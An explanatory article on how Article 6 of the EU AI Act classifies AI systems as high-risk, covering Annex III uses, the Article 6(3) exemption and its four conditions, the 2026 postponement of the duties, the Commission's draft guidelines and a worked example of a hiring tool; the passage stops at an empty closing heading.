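# Article 6 of the EU AI Act: how AI systems are classified as high-risk

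## The rule adopted in 2024 and where it came from

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 6 sets out the rules for classifying systems as "high-risk". Companies may sell these systems and public bodies may use them, subject to the strictest duties the Act imposes on any lawful AI system.

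The European Commission's *AI Act* web page sets out four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems come next. The third level covers systems that have only transparency duties. For example, people who chat with a bot must be told that it is a machine. All other systems, which in the Commission's view make up most AI, have no mandatory duties. The levels overlap a little, since a high-risk system that talks to people also has transparency duties.

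Most duties for high-risk AI systems fall on the provider. A provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. (Both definitions are in Article 3; the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the current text.) A firm that sells a CV-sorting program is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. An employer that builds its own program is both provider and deployer.

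Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems have duties under Chapter III of the Act. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, govern its training and test data, write technical documentation, build in logging, give deployers usable instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also run a quality management system, put the AI system through a conformity assessment and affix the CE marking. Deployers must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. Article 99, in the final text from the Council of the EU (2024), sets the maximum fine for breaching these duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. The duties do not apply before December 2027 because a 2026 amendment postponed them, as the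 timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows.

### Two routes and eight areas

An AI system can be classified as high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an independent body to assess that product. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it is meant for one of the uses listed in Annex III, which groups them into eight areas.

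| Area in Annex III | One of the listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, for instance by their faces |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding who gains admission to a school or course |
| Employment and management of workers | Filtering job applications |
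| Essential private and public services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Assessing how reliable a piece of evidence is |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine asylum or visa applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge to research and interpret facts and law |

The areas are only headings, and a system counts only if it matches a use listed under one of them. Many AI systems in banks, schools and personnel offices fall under a heading but match no listed use. Credit scoring is listed, but the same entry expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. According to *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, a 2026 study of German startups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a shift-planning tool that uses predicted customer flow may be low-risk, while one that uses the characteristics of individual employees might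 easily be high-risk.

### Intended purpose

Annex III classifies AI systems by their intended purpose, so the same document-analysis program may be high-risk in a personnel department and unregulated in marketing. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider specifies it in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation.

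Classification therefore starts with what the provider says the system is for. The provider has to classify the system before any customer uses it, so there is no actual use to examine. Article 3(13) separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour. The provider of a high-risk system must take such misuse into account when managing risks, but on the wording of the definitions, misuse alone does not make a system high-risk. If a deployer puts a system that was not high-risk to a listed use, Article 25 can make that deployer responsible as a provider.

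Providers might try to avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May 2026, such an exclusion does not help a provider whose examples or product positioning promote those uses. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including them, in particular where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and thinks it may set a high bar, since many providers advertise the same product for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

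The presumption is in slight tension with Article 3(12), which defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies. A provider that doesn't mention recruitment has not obviously specified it, and foreseeability is part of the definition of misuse. However, a provider that sells a system for any office task has arguably specified recruitment too. The draft also takes contracts, terms of service and usage policies into account when determining intended purpose. Article 3(12) names none of these, though some may qualify as "statements". Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative answer.

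### From an automatic rule to a rule with exceptions

The phrase "high-risk AI" is older than the Act. In a briefing on the Act's origins, the European Parliament (2024) traces its calls for legislation to recommendations on robotics in 2017. In resolutions of 2020 and 2021, it asked for strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for operators of high-risk AI systems.

The Commission, which drafts EU laws, adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021. Under the proposal, any system intended for a use listed in Annex III was high-risk, without exception. The proposal then needed the agreement of the Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. Parliament's lead negotiators at first wanted a longer list. Agence Europe reported that their draft would add systems intended for children, systems that political parties use to sway voters, and systems able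 to write informative or scientific articles.

The Council and Parliament both came to favour exempting some listed uses from high-risk classification. The Council's text of 6 December 2022 excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the relevant action or decision. Under Parliament's text of 14 June 2023, a listed use was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider who saw no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would then have had three months to respond. Article 6(3) as adopted combines the two approaches by exempting a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

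The two exclusions drew a protest from 118 civil society organisations, which called on legislators to restore the Commission's wording. Their statement, Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), objects mainly that the company subject to the law would decide whether the law applied to it. The signatories expected this to cause legal uncertainty and diverging interpretations across member states. They also expected authorities to lack the resources to check developers' self-assessments, which would leave careful developers at a disadvantage against unscrupulous ones. Their word "unilaterally" was too strong for Parliament's version, which required notice to an authority, but it fits the compromise that followed better.

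The Council's presidency described that compromise in a note of 25 September 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023), and called it a "rule-exception approach". Listed uses would be high-risk by default, but a provider could claim the exception by assessing its own system against three criteria. The compromise dropped the advance notice and its three-month window. Instead, the provider would document its assessment, hand it over on request and register the system in a database, while authorities could make random checks and order corrections. According to the note, Parliament wanted looser criteria that would leave providers more freedom.

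The presidency also proposed giving up an exemption the Council had wanted in the list itself, for micro and small enterprises in credit scoring and in life and health insurance. It reasoned that the effect on a person's rights does not depend on the size of the company.

Talks on 2 and 3 October 2023 ended without agreement on either the classification rule or the list, as the Council of the EU (2023) recorded in its next note under the same title. Euractiv, in *AI Act* (2023), then reported that the lead members of Parliament had circulated a new version of the rule that kept the exemption despite a negative opinion from Parliament's lawyers. Schmalenberger (2023) asked Parliament for a copy of that opinion in a public request for documents, *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*. Parliament replied that its Legal Service had produced no formal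 opinion, only an informal "non-paper" of 13 October 2023 on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III, which Parliament then published. The lead members responded to the lawyers' objection by adjusting the criteria. Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* describes the revised version as largely upholding the exemption, with room for systems that have minimal influence on the outcome of a decision.

The institutions reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024). The exemption now had four conditions instead of three, and it did not apply to any system that profiles people. Article 80 lets market surveillance authorities re-examine a provider's claim to the exemption and provides for fines if the provider misclassified a system to escape the requirements.

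The rule deals fairly well with the 118 organisations' fear that self-assessment would leave no trace, since the provider must keep a file and has a public-law duty to register. But the provider still decides first. It may classify its system as exempt, register it and start selling it, and an authority checks the classification only afterwards, if it has enough staff.

### How many systems

In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The figure matters because compliance is expensive. In a 2021 study supporting that assessment, Renda and colleagues estimated that compliance for one product would cost a company of 50 people €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year.

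An early check on the forecast came from appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. Its *AI Act* (2023) classified 106 AI systems under the drafts available at the time. The systems came from a public library of business examples and covered ten company functions, such as purchasing and marketing. The study classed 19 as high-risk (18%), 44 as low-risk (42%), 42 as unclear (40%) and one as possibly prohibited. The high-risk share could be anything from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases were resolved. Nine of the 10 systems in human resources were high-risk, while none in marketing and sales were.

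The unclear cases are more informative because they resulted from the wording of the drafts. For example, the researchers could not tell whether a system that predicts when a machine needs maintenance counts as a "safety component" when it is not part of that machine. Based on their discussions with the European institutions, they reported that most of the unclear cases could end up in the lower-risk class. These shares are now out of date. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the classification took no account of the Article 6(3) exemption and that the examples lean towards industry and Germany.

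The 2026 startup study by the same institute is based on the adopted Act. The study collected 2,451 uses of AI from the public materials of 628 German startups. Five language models voted on the class of each use, and human reviewers then checked the results. Of the 559 startups that could be classified, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had transparency duties only and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk. The models had marked 197 startups as high-risk, and the reviewers moved 55 of them to a lower class.

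The appliedAI Institute for Europe's data are too weak to support its conclusion that the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% does not hold for German AI startups. The Commission estimated a share of applications, whereas the institute counted companies, classifying each by its riskiest use. The startups had about four uses each, and one high-risk use was enough for the whole company to count as high-risk, so the share of uses that are high-risk is probably lower than a quarter. The institute also left out the Article 6(3) exemption because there was no official guidance on it, which raises the count further. A sample of startups also provides little evidence about large firms or public authorities. The Commission's 2021 estimate may well have been too low, but this study cannot show by how much.

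### How the list can change

The share can also change because the Commission may amend Annex III by delegated act, a legal instrument that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under Article 7(1), the Commission may add or modify a use if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Article 7(2) gives eleven criteria for judging the risk, including how far people depend on the outcome, whether they can opt out, how easily a wrong result can be reversed, and what benefit the system brings. To remove a use under Article 7(3), the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it does not lower the overall level of protection.

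A ninth area is beyond these powers and would take a new law.

The Commission can also amend the exemption. Article 6(6) allows it to add or modify conditions where there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk, while Article 6(7) requires it to delete a condition where the same standard of evidence shows that deletion is necessary for protection. Under Article 6(8), no change may reduce the overall level of protection. The text that Osborne Clarke updated on 30 July 2026 still had the four conditions in their 2024 wording.

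Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III needs amending. The 2024 text also requires a broader evaluation by August 2028 and every four years after that, which covers whether to extend the annex's existing areas or add new ones.

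## The postponement and the late guidelines, 2025 to 2026

Article 113 of the 2024 Act set two starting dates for high-risk AI systems, both reproduced in the law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). The rules for listed uses were to apply from 2 August 2026, the general starting date for the Act. Article 6(1), which covers products, and the corresponding obligations were to apply from 2 August 2027. In July 2026, days before the first date, an amending law delayed the rules for listed uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

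The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 6 is in Section 1, so the classification rule does not apply yet, and a provider that classifies its system today is preparing for when it does. Other parts of the Act kept their dates. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and most of the transparency duties started in August 2026.

### Missing standards, authorities and guidance

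The requirements in Chapter III are general. For example, a system must be suitably accurate and robust, but the Act gives no threshold or test method. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, are supposed to supply that detail. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it. A provider can also comply without a standard, but must then show by its own means that its system meets the requirement.

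In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, according to Parliament's timeline, *AI Act*. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed. The first standard came out more than a year later.

The Commission's consultations in 2025 revealed that member states were also late in designating the authorities that supervise the Act and the bodies that carry out conformity assessments.

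The Commission then missed its deadline for publishing guidelines on classification. Article 6(5), quoted in Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines*, required it to publish them by 2 February 2026, together with "a comprehensive list of practical examples" of systems that are and are not high-risk. On 21 January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU's guidelines for risky AI systems to see finalization delay* that the Commission would publish only a draft later that month and expected to adopt the final text in March or April. He linked the delay to the Commission's prioritizing amendments to the Act.

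The Commission gave a different reason five days later. Renate Nikolay, one of its deputy directors-general, said that the guidance had to provide legal certainty and that the Commission needed more time, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A spokesperson said the Commission was still integrating feedback. The draft was then delayed again, which CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* counts as a second missed deadline.

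Both explanations may be true, but Bertuzzi's is awkward for the Commission. If he is right, the guidance was delayed partly because the Commission was working on its proposal to postpone the rules, and that proposal cited the lack of guidance as one of the reasons for postponing them.

### The November 2025 proposal

The Commission adopted the proposal, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, and the Council of the EU circulated it the next day. William Fry calls its main provision a "stop the clock mechanism", although the proposal would still have set a final date for the postponement to end.

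Under the proposed Article 113, the Commission would adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance with Chapter III" were available. The rules would start six months after that decision for listed uses and twelve months after it for products. They would apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products at the latest, even without a decision. For example, a decision on 1 October 2026 would have started the rules for listed uses on 1 April 2027 and those for products on 1 October 2027.

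The Commission could have started the countdown before standards were finished. A recital (one of the numbered explanations that precede an EU law's articles) listed harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines as measures that the mechanism "may include". Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission itself can adopt where standards are lacking. The Commission would have judged whether the available measures were adequate, so guidelines alone could have been enough.

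| High-risk AI systems | 2024 text | November 2025 proposal | Law since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, Article 6(2) | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, Article 6(1) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament and the Council kept the proposal's latest dates and dropped the decision. Recital 40 of the adopted law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not directly explain the change, but it calls on the Commission to have its support measures ready in good time, "to ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays". Legal certainty is probably also the reason for the fixed dates. Under the proposal, the provider of a hiring tool might have had only six months' notice before the rules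 applied, and the timing would have depended on the Commission, which was behind with its guidelines.

Because the dates are fixed, the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready ahead of time, and if the standards are late again, only another amendment can move the dates.

### Arguments for and against the delay

The Commission mainly argued that complying without standards, guidance and national authorities would cost businesses and public bodies significantly more. This is plausible, because a provider that designs its tests and documentation before the standards exist may have to redo some of that work.

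Industry's views entered the proposal through the Commission's consultations. A call for evidence in autumn 2025 drew 513 responses from a wide range of stakeholders, and 106 small and medium-sized firms answered a separate panel. According to the Commission's summary, respondents broadly agreed that some digital rules should be simpler to apply, and many different groups supported lower compliance costs. This doesn't mean they all wanted a delay. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal, which also simplified several other duties, would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. This estimate doesn't isolate the savings from the delay.

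The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It described the amendments as technical and saw no policy options that it could meaningfully compare. This is hard to accept for the dates, because the Commission could have compared obvious alternatives, such as a shorter delay or one limited to the duties that depend most on standards.

The EU's data protection bodies raised the second of these alternatives in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026. They are the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions. They acknowledged that some of the reasons for the delay might be "at least partially objective", but were concerned about its effect on fundamental rights while AI was developing so quickly. They asked the legislators to consider keeping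 the original timetable for some duties.

The legislators did not do so for any provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system. Their reason, given in recital 40, is that guidance and standards reduce the risk that member states interpret and apply the rules differently. This is reasonable for accuracy or robustness, where the details are technical, but less convincing for simpler duties such as assigning a competent person to oversee a system.

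Supporters of the delay can also point out that data protection law still applies, for example, to the personal data in a hiring tool. But that law mainly binds whoever decides why and how to use the data, typically the employer, while most of the AI Act's duties fall on the company that built the tool.

The data protection bodies had more success in opposing the Commission's plan to abolish registration for systems whose providers claim the Article 6(3) exemption. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) argued that this would encourage providers to claim exemptions unduly to avoid public scrutiny. The 118 civil society organisations that protested in 2023 had raised a similar objection to self-assessment. The adopted law keeps the registration duty in a simplified form.

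### From deal to law

Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026, according to a note from the Council of the EU, or on 7 May, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The member states' representatives confirmed the text on 13 May.

The Official Journal gives the remaining dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) also reports the Council's approval. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation in Strasbourg on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but this matches neither vote and may be an error for 29 June.

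The law took effect six days before the duties for listed uses would have started. If the procedure had run past 2 August, those duties would have applied with no harmonised standard and with the guidelines still in draft. A careful provider therefore had to keep preparing for the old date until late July, even though the institutions had agreed on a new one in May.

### Systems already on the market

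Article 111(2) exempts high-risk AI systems from the Act if they were on the market or in service before the relevant starting date, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. The Act's bans still apply to these systems.

Under Recital 39, the exemption applies to a "type and model" rather than to each unit. If a provider lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before the starting date, it may keep selling units of the same type and model without additional obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

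Suppose two companies sell similar tools for ranking job applicants. One company makes its first sale in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged. It can still sell the tool to new customers in 2032 without meeting the requirements of Chapter III, and employers who use the tool have no deployer duties under that chapter. The other company makes its first sale in January 2028, so even if its tool does exactly the same thing, it must comply from the start, including the conformity assessment.

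The first company loses this advantage and must comply in full if it significantly changes the design, for instance by replacing the model that ranks the applicants. Correcting a spelling mistake in the interface clearly isn't a significant change, but regular retraining on new data is harder to judge. Recital 177 of the 2024 Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment, but an exempt system may never have had one. In November 2025 the Commission announced guidelines on substantial modification, which may help.

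As an exception, providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. If the first company also markets its tool to city administrations, it probably has to meet this deadline. The postponement did not change the 2030 deadline, which now falls two years and eight months after the rules for listed uses start to apply, instead of four years.

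Because of the exemption, the delay will have lasting effects. Under the 2024 text, the cut-off was 2 August 2026, so a hiring tool that first went on sale in March 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Now it may never have to, unless its design changes or it is intended for public authorities. Providers also have a reason to sell one unit before December 2027 and to avoid major improvements afterwards.

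Moving the cut-off by sixteen months changes which systems will ever have to meet the Act's requirements, even if the wording of those requirements stayed the same. This undermines one of the Commission's arguments. It expected its proposal not to alter the Act's impact on fundamental rights because the amendments did not affect which systems the Act regulates or what it requires of them.

### The guidelines and the standards since May 2026

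The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, three and a half months after the legal deadline for the final version. The draft has three parts, covering general principles, regulated products and listed uses. Article 6(5) requires a comprehensive list of examples, but the Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may be updated. A complete list would hardly be possible given how many uses of AI there are, but a provider whose system resembles none of the examples will still have to interpret the law itself.

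The Commission first invited comments on the draft guidelines until 23 June. It was then unclear when it would finish the guidelines or whether it would consult again, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It later extended the consultation to 23 July and reportedly planned to adopt the guidelines by the end of 2026. There was no sign of a final version in early December. The final text will have to reflect the adopted Digital Omnibus, which narrowed the definition of "safety component" and moved machinery to a separate regime.

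The amended Article 113 expressly excludes Article 6(5) from the postponement. Providers have until December 2027 or August 2028 to comply, but the Commission's deadline for the guidelines is still 2 February 2026. Article 6(5) sets no penalty for missing that deadline.

Progress on the standards is slower. According to Parliament's timeline, only one had been published by October 2026, on quality management systems for providers of AI systems, and the rest were still under development. The timeline lists no reference to the published standard in the Official Journal, which the presumption of compliance requires. Even with that reference, the standard would help providers organise their work but would not settle questions such as how to test a system's accuracy.

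The new law also requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the Act fits together with EU product law, a year before the rules for products start. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must also publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. If the guidance arrives on that day, providers of systems for listed uses will have three months to apply it.

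## Uses listed in Annex III and the exemption from them

An AI system whose intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III is high-risk unless it meets at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3) and does not profile people. The provider assesses whether the system meets these criteria.

Most of the detail on these questions comes from the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. They are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers them a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach and suggests that national market surveillance authorities will follow that approach.

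### Whether the use is listed

The law enforcement entries in Annex III cover only systems for law enforcement authorities and for private bodies acting on their behalf. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering acts on its own behalf, so the European Commission places its system outside those entries.

A system used for a purpose listed in Annex III is still covered by the list if a person makes the final decision. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. Human oversight is also required for high-risk AI systems, and it would be odd if a provider could avoid all the requirements by meeting that one. The human role matters only for the exemption, where it can help to show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system improves work a person has already finished.

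One of the draft's hiring examples is a background check that gives applicants a risk score. The system is high-risk even though a caseworker formally reviews the files, because an employer with many applications may drop the "high risk" ones before anyone opens them.

Providers of general-purpose systems often name no particular use. The European Commission presumes that a broadly marketed system is also meant for high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. It expects any limits to be clear, concrete and coherent across all of the provider's materials. For example, an office assistant would be high-risk if its terms of service forbade using it for recruitment while its website showed it picking the best applicants.

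If the exclusion is consistent but an employer still adapts the assistant to rank applicants, Article 25 can make the employer the provider. The original provider must then normally hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing. Under the 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council, the original provider has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

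### Sole traders and business data

Several listed uses, including credit scoring, cover only systems that evaluate "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies. The credit entry therefore doesn't cover a system that scores only companies from their balance sheets, but it does cover one that also scores people.

The draft is less clear about sole traders. The European Commission counts them as natural persons, even in their commercial activity. But in the example that follows, the Commission concludes that a system scoring the owner of a business that is not a legal entity does not evaluate a natural person if the system uses only business data.

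This is hard to reconcile with Annex III, which covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons and makes no distinction by type of data. If a florist who trades under her own name applies for a loan to buy a van, she is the borrower, because her business has no legal existence apart from her, and she goes without the loan if the score is low. The entry depends on whom the system evaluates, not on what the loan is for, though the Commission could answer that lending to a small business differs from consumer lending and that the florist should be treated like a company of the same size, which may be sensible policy.

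In the employment area, the draft classifies systems by their effect on the person, rather than by the type of data as it does for credit. It treats a platform that ranks self-employed service providers as high-risk because the ranking affects their access to work. A system for comparing tenders can also be high-risk if it in effect selects or excludes the self-employed person behind a tender. Until the final guidelines or a court resolves this difference between the two areas, a provider that scores sole traders would be safer treating its system as high-risk.

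### The four conditions

To be exempt, a system with a listed use needs to meet only one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also rules out any separate assessment of risk, so a provider whose system meets none of the conditions cannot obtain the exemption by arguing that the system is harmless for some other reason.

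| Condition | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for a human assessment |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging errors or contradictions in finished work | Checking a person's decision and offering a substantially different one |
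| (c) Detecting decision-making patterns or deviations from them | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with past ones, for quality assurance | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| (d) Preparatory task | Showing an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision | Recommending how to decide a particular case |

Condition (a) depends on whether the system makes a value judgement. A program for visa files can scan documents, convert them to text, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, and still qualify for the exemption. It loses the exemption if it hides documents, ranks them by merit or assesses the applicant's credibility.

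Condition (d), which covers preparatory tasks, is similar to the condition for narrow procedural tasks but depends more on timing. A preparatory task comes before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. A narrow procedural task done before the assessment may meet both conditions. Giving the official general information counts as preparation, but evaluating the individual case does not, even if the official is free to ignore the evaluation.

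Condition (b) is the hardest to apply. According to the Commission, the improvement should not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. But flagging an error in a finished benefits decision is useful mainly because the official can then correct it, and the correction may change how much money someone receives. The best way to reconcile the two is probably to say that the official, not the system, makes the change, though the draft doesn't say this explicitly.

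Condition (c) is more permissive than (b) because it expressly allows a person to revise the earlier assessment after a proper review, which must cover the original evidence as well as the system's findings. A provider whose tool finds errors by comparing new decisions with old ones may therefore be better off relying on (c).

### Profiling

The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. According to the European Commission, processing counts as profiling if it is automated, uses personal data and aims to evaluate personal aspects of someone. AI systems always involve automated processing, so only the other two conditions need checking.

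Under Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles people is "always" high-risk. The conditions for exempting other listed systems test whether the output could materially influence a decision, but the degree of influence is irrelevant when a system profiles people. The legislators seem to have regarded the automated evaluation of a person as a significant risk in itself. The rule also prevents a provider from avoiding this classification by presenting a personality score as mere preparation for an interview.

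Profiling involves some prediction, assessment or judgement about a person, so handling personal data is not enough on its own. Sorting people by age, sex or height, for example, is not necessarily profiling. A customs system that assesses the risk of a consignment from its route and container number does not profile anyone, because it evaluates the goods.

A system can lose the exemption by profiling people other than those the decision concerns. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses a system to check whether its recruiters are departing from earlier hiring patterns. The system could meet condition (c), but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A similar audit that uses only anonymised records of past hiring decisions is exempt because it does not evaluate individuals.

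### Linked systems and AI agents

A provider might try to split a high-risk system into several parts, each of which meets a condition for exemption. The European Commission therefore assesses linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The same applies to AI agents, which carry out chains of actions with some independence. If one agent extracts work histories from CVs, a second compares them with the job description and a third writes a shortlist, the first might be exempt on its own, but the combination is high-risk.

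A component can keep the exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and its output does not materially influence the examination of an individual case. This test works well when one provider sells the whole combination. It is less clear how the test applies when an employer buys a CV converter from one company and a ranking tool from another. The converter structures the data that the ranking tool uses, but the converter's provider may not know that the ranking tool exists.

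Article 6(3) has no express exception for linked systems. The Commission's reading is convincing only if the linked systems form one AI system with one intended purpose. In the employer's case, it would make more sense to leave the high-risk duties with the provider of the ranking tool and assess the converter by the purpose its own provider intended.

If the ranking company builds the converter into its own product, Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the ranking company needs to comply. The 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine.

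### Two versions of a hiring tool

Suppose a company wants to start selling a recruitment tool in January 2028. The tool reads job applications, scores them against the vacancy and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter can change the order and decides whom to invite.

A system intended to rank job applicants has a use listed in Annex III, because point 4(a) covers systems for recruitment, in particular for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. This is true even if the recruiter can change the order, because the European Commission considers it enough that an evaluation "appreciably influences" the decision, for example by putting some applicants ahead of others.

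The tool meets none of the four conditions. Ranking is a value judgement, so the task is not narrowly procedural. There is no finished human assessment for the tool to improve or to compare with earlier ones. Scoring each applicant is a specific evaluation of the case, so it goes beyond preparatory work. The tool also almost certainly profiles the applicants, because it uses their personal data to assess how well they would do the job. It is therefore high-risk, and the company must meet the requirements of Chapter III before selling it.

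If the company removes the scores and the ranking so that the tool only converts CVs into a common format, the Commission still treats this as a listed use because the tool analyses applications. However, the Commission accepts that it may qualify as a preparatory task. The tool can also sort degrees into standard categories if it gives them no evaluative weight. It does not profile anyone, since rearranging a CV involves no judgement about the applicant. The company can therefore claim the exemption.

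The second version could easily become high-risk again. The draft exempts a system that organises CVs in a searchable database. But a sourcing tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience or technical skills, and shortlists matching people is high-risk under the draft. A recruiter who searches the database for five years' experience in accounting also gets a list of matching people. The sourcing tool probably does more of the selection, and it searches social media and job boards as well as the agency's own files. Still, the draft does not explain how advanced a CV database's search can be before the database counts as a sourcing tool.

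Other examples depend on who sets the criteria or who uses the result:

- A system that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk.
- An employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk. A tool that ranks vacancies for a candidate, and shows the result only to that candidate, is outside the listed use altogether.

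### Documentation and registration

A provider that claims the exemption avoids the Chapter III duties for high-risk systems, and so do its customers. Other laws, such as the GDPR, may still apply. Article 6(4) still requires the provider to document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and to give the file to the authorities on request. Under the European Commission's draft, the file should describe the intended purpose, identify the listed use, and explain which condition applies, why it applies, and why the system does no profiling.

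The provider must also register the system in an EU database under Article 49(2). The Commission proposed removing this duty, but the European Parliament and Council kept it, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in recital 22 of the amending law. They removed two items that the 2024 text required providers to enter: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the member states where the system was available.

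The database entry still names the condition the provider relies on, but no longer gives the provider's reasons. Omitting them saves little work, because the provider must still write them down for its file. A journalist or a rejected applicant can now learn that a provider claims its hiring tool performs a preparatory task, but not why the provider thinks so. The draft encourages employers and other deployers to check the database before buying, but they will have to ask the provider for its reasoning.

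The duties also apply to some very simple tools. The Commission says that a system that acknowledges job applications by email, using the applicant's name and pronouns, has a listed use but is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. Its provider would still have to assess and register it. A system that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements falls outside the listed use, so its provider has neither duty. The extra paperwork for the email tool seems hard to justify, since the tool has no effect on who gets the job.

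### Checks and penalties

According to the European Commission, a market surveillance authority that rejects a provider's claim to the exemption can use Article 80 to require the provider to comply with the rules for high-risk AI systems and take corrective action. Fines are for providers that misclassified a system to escape those rules.

A company that misread condition (b) in good faith should therefore first receive an order to comply, while one that hid a scoring function to avoid the rules risks an immediate fine. The file required by Article 6(4) will often be the main evidence of whether the company acted in good faith.

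With some exceptions, the European Parliament and Council gave the checks on systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, rather than to national authorities. A developer that sells an office assistant built on its own model would therefore usually have to defend the assistant's classification to the AI Office.

### Disputes over the exemption

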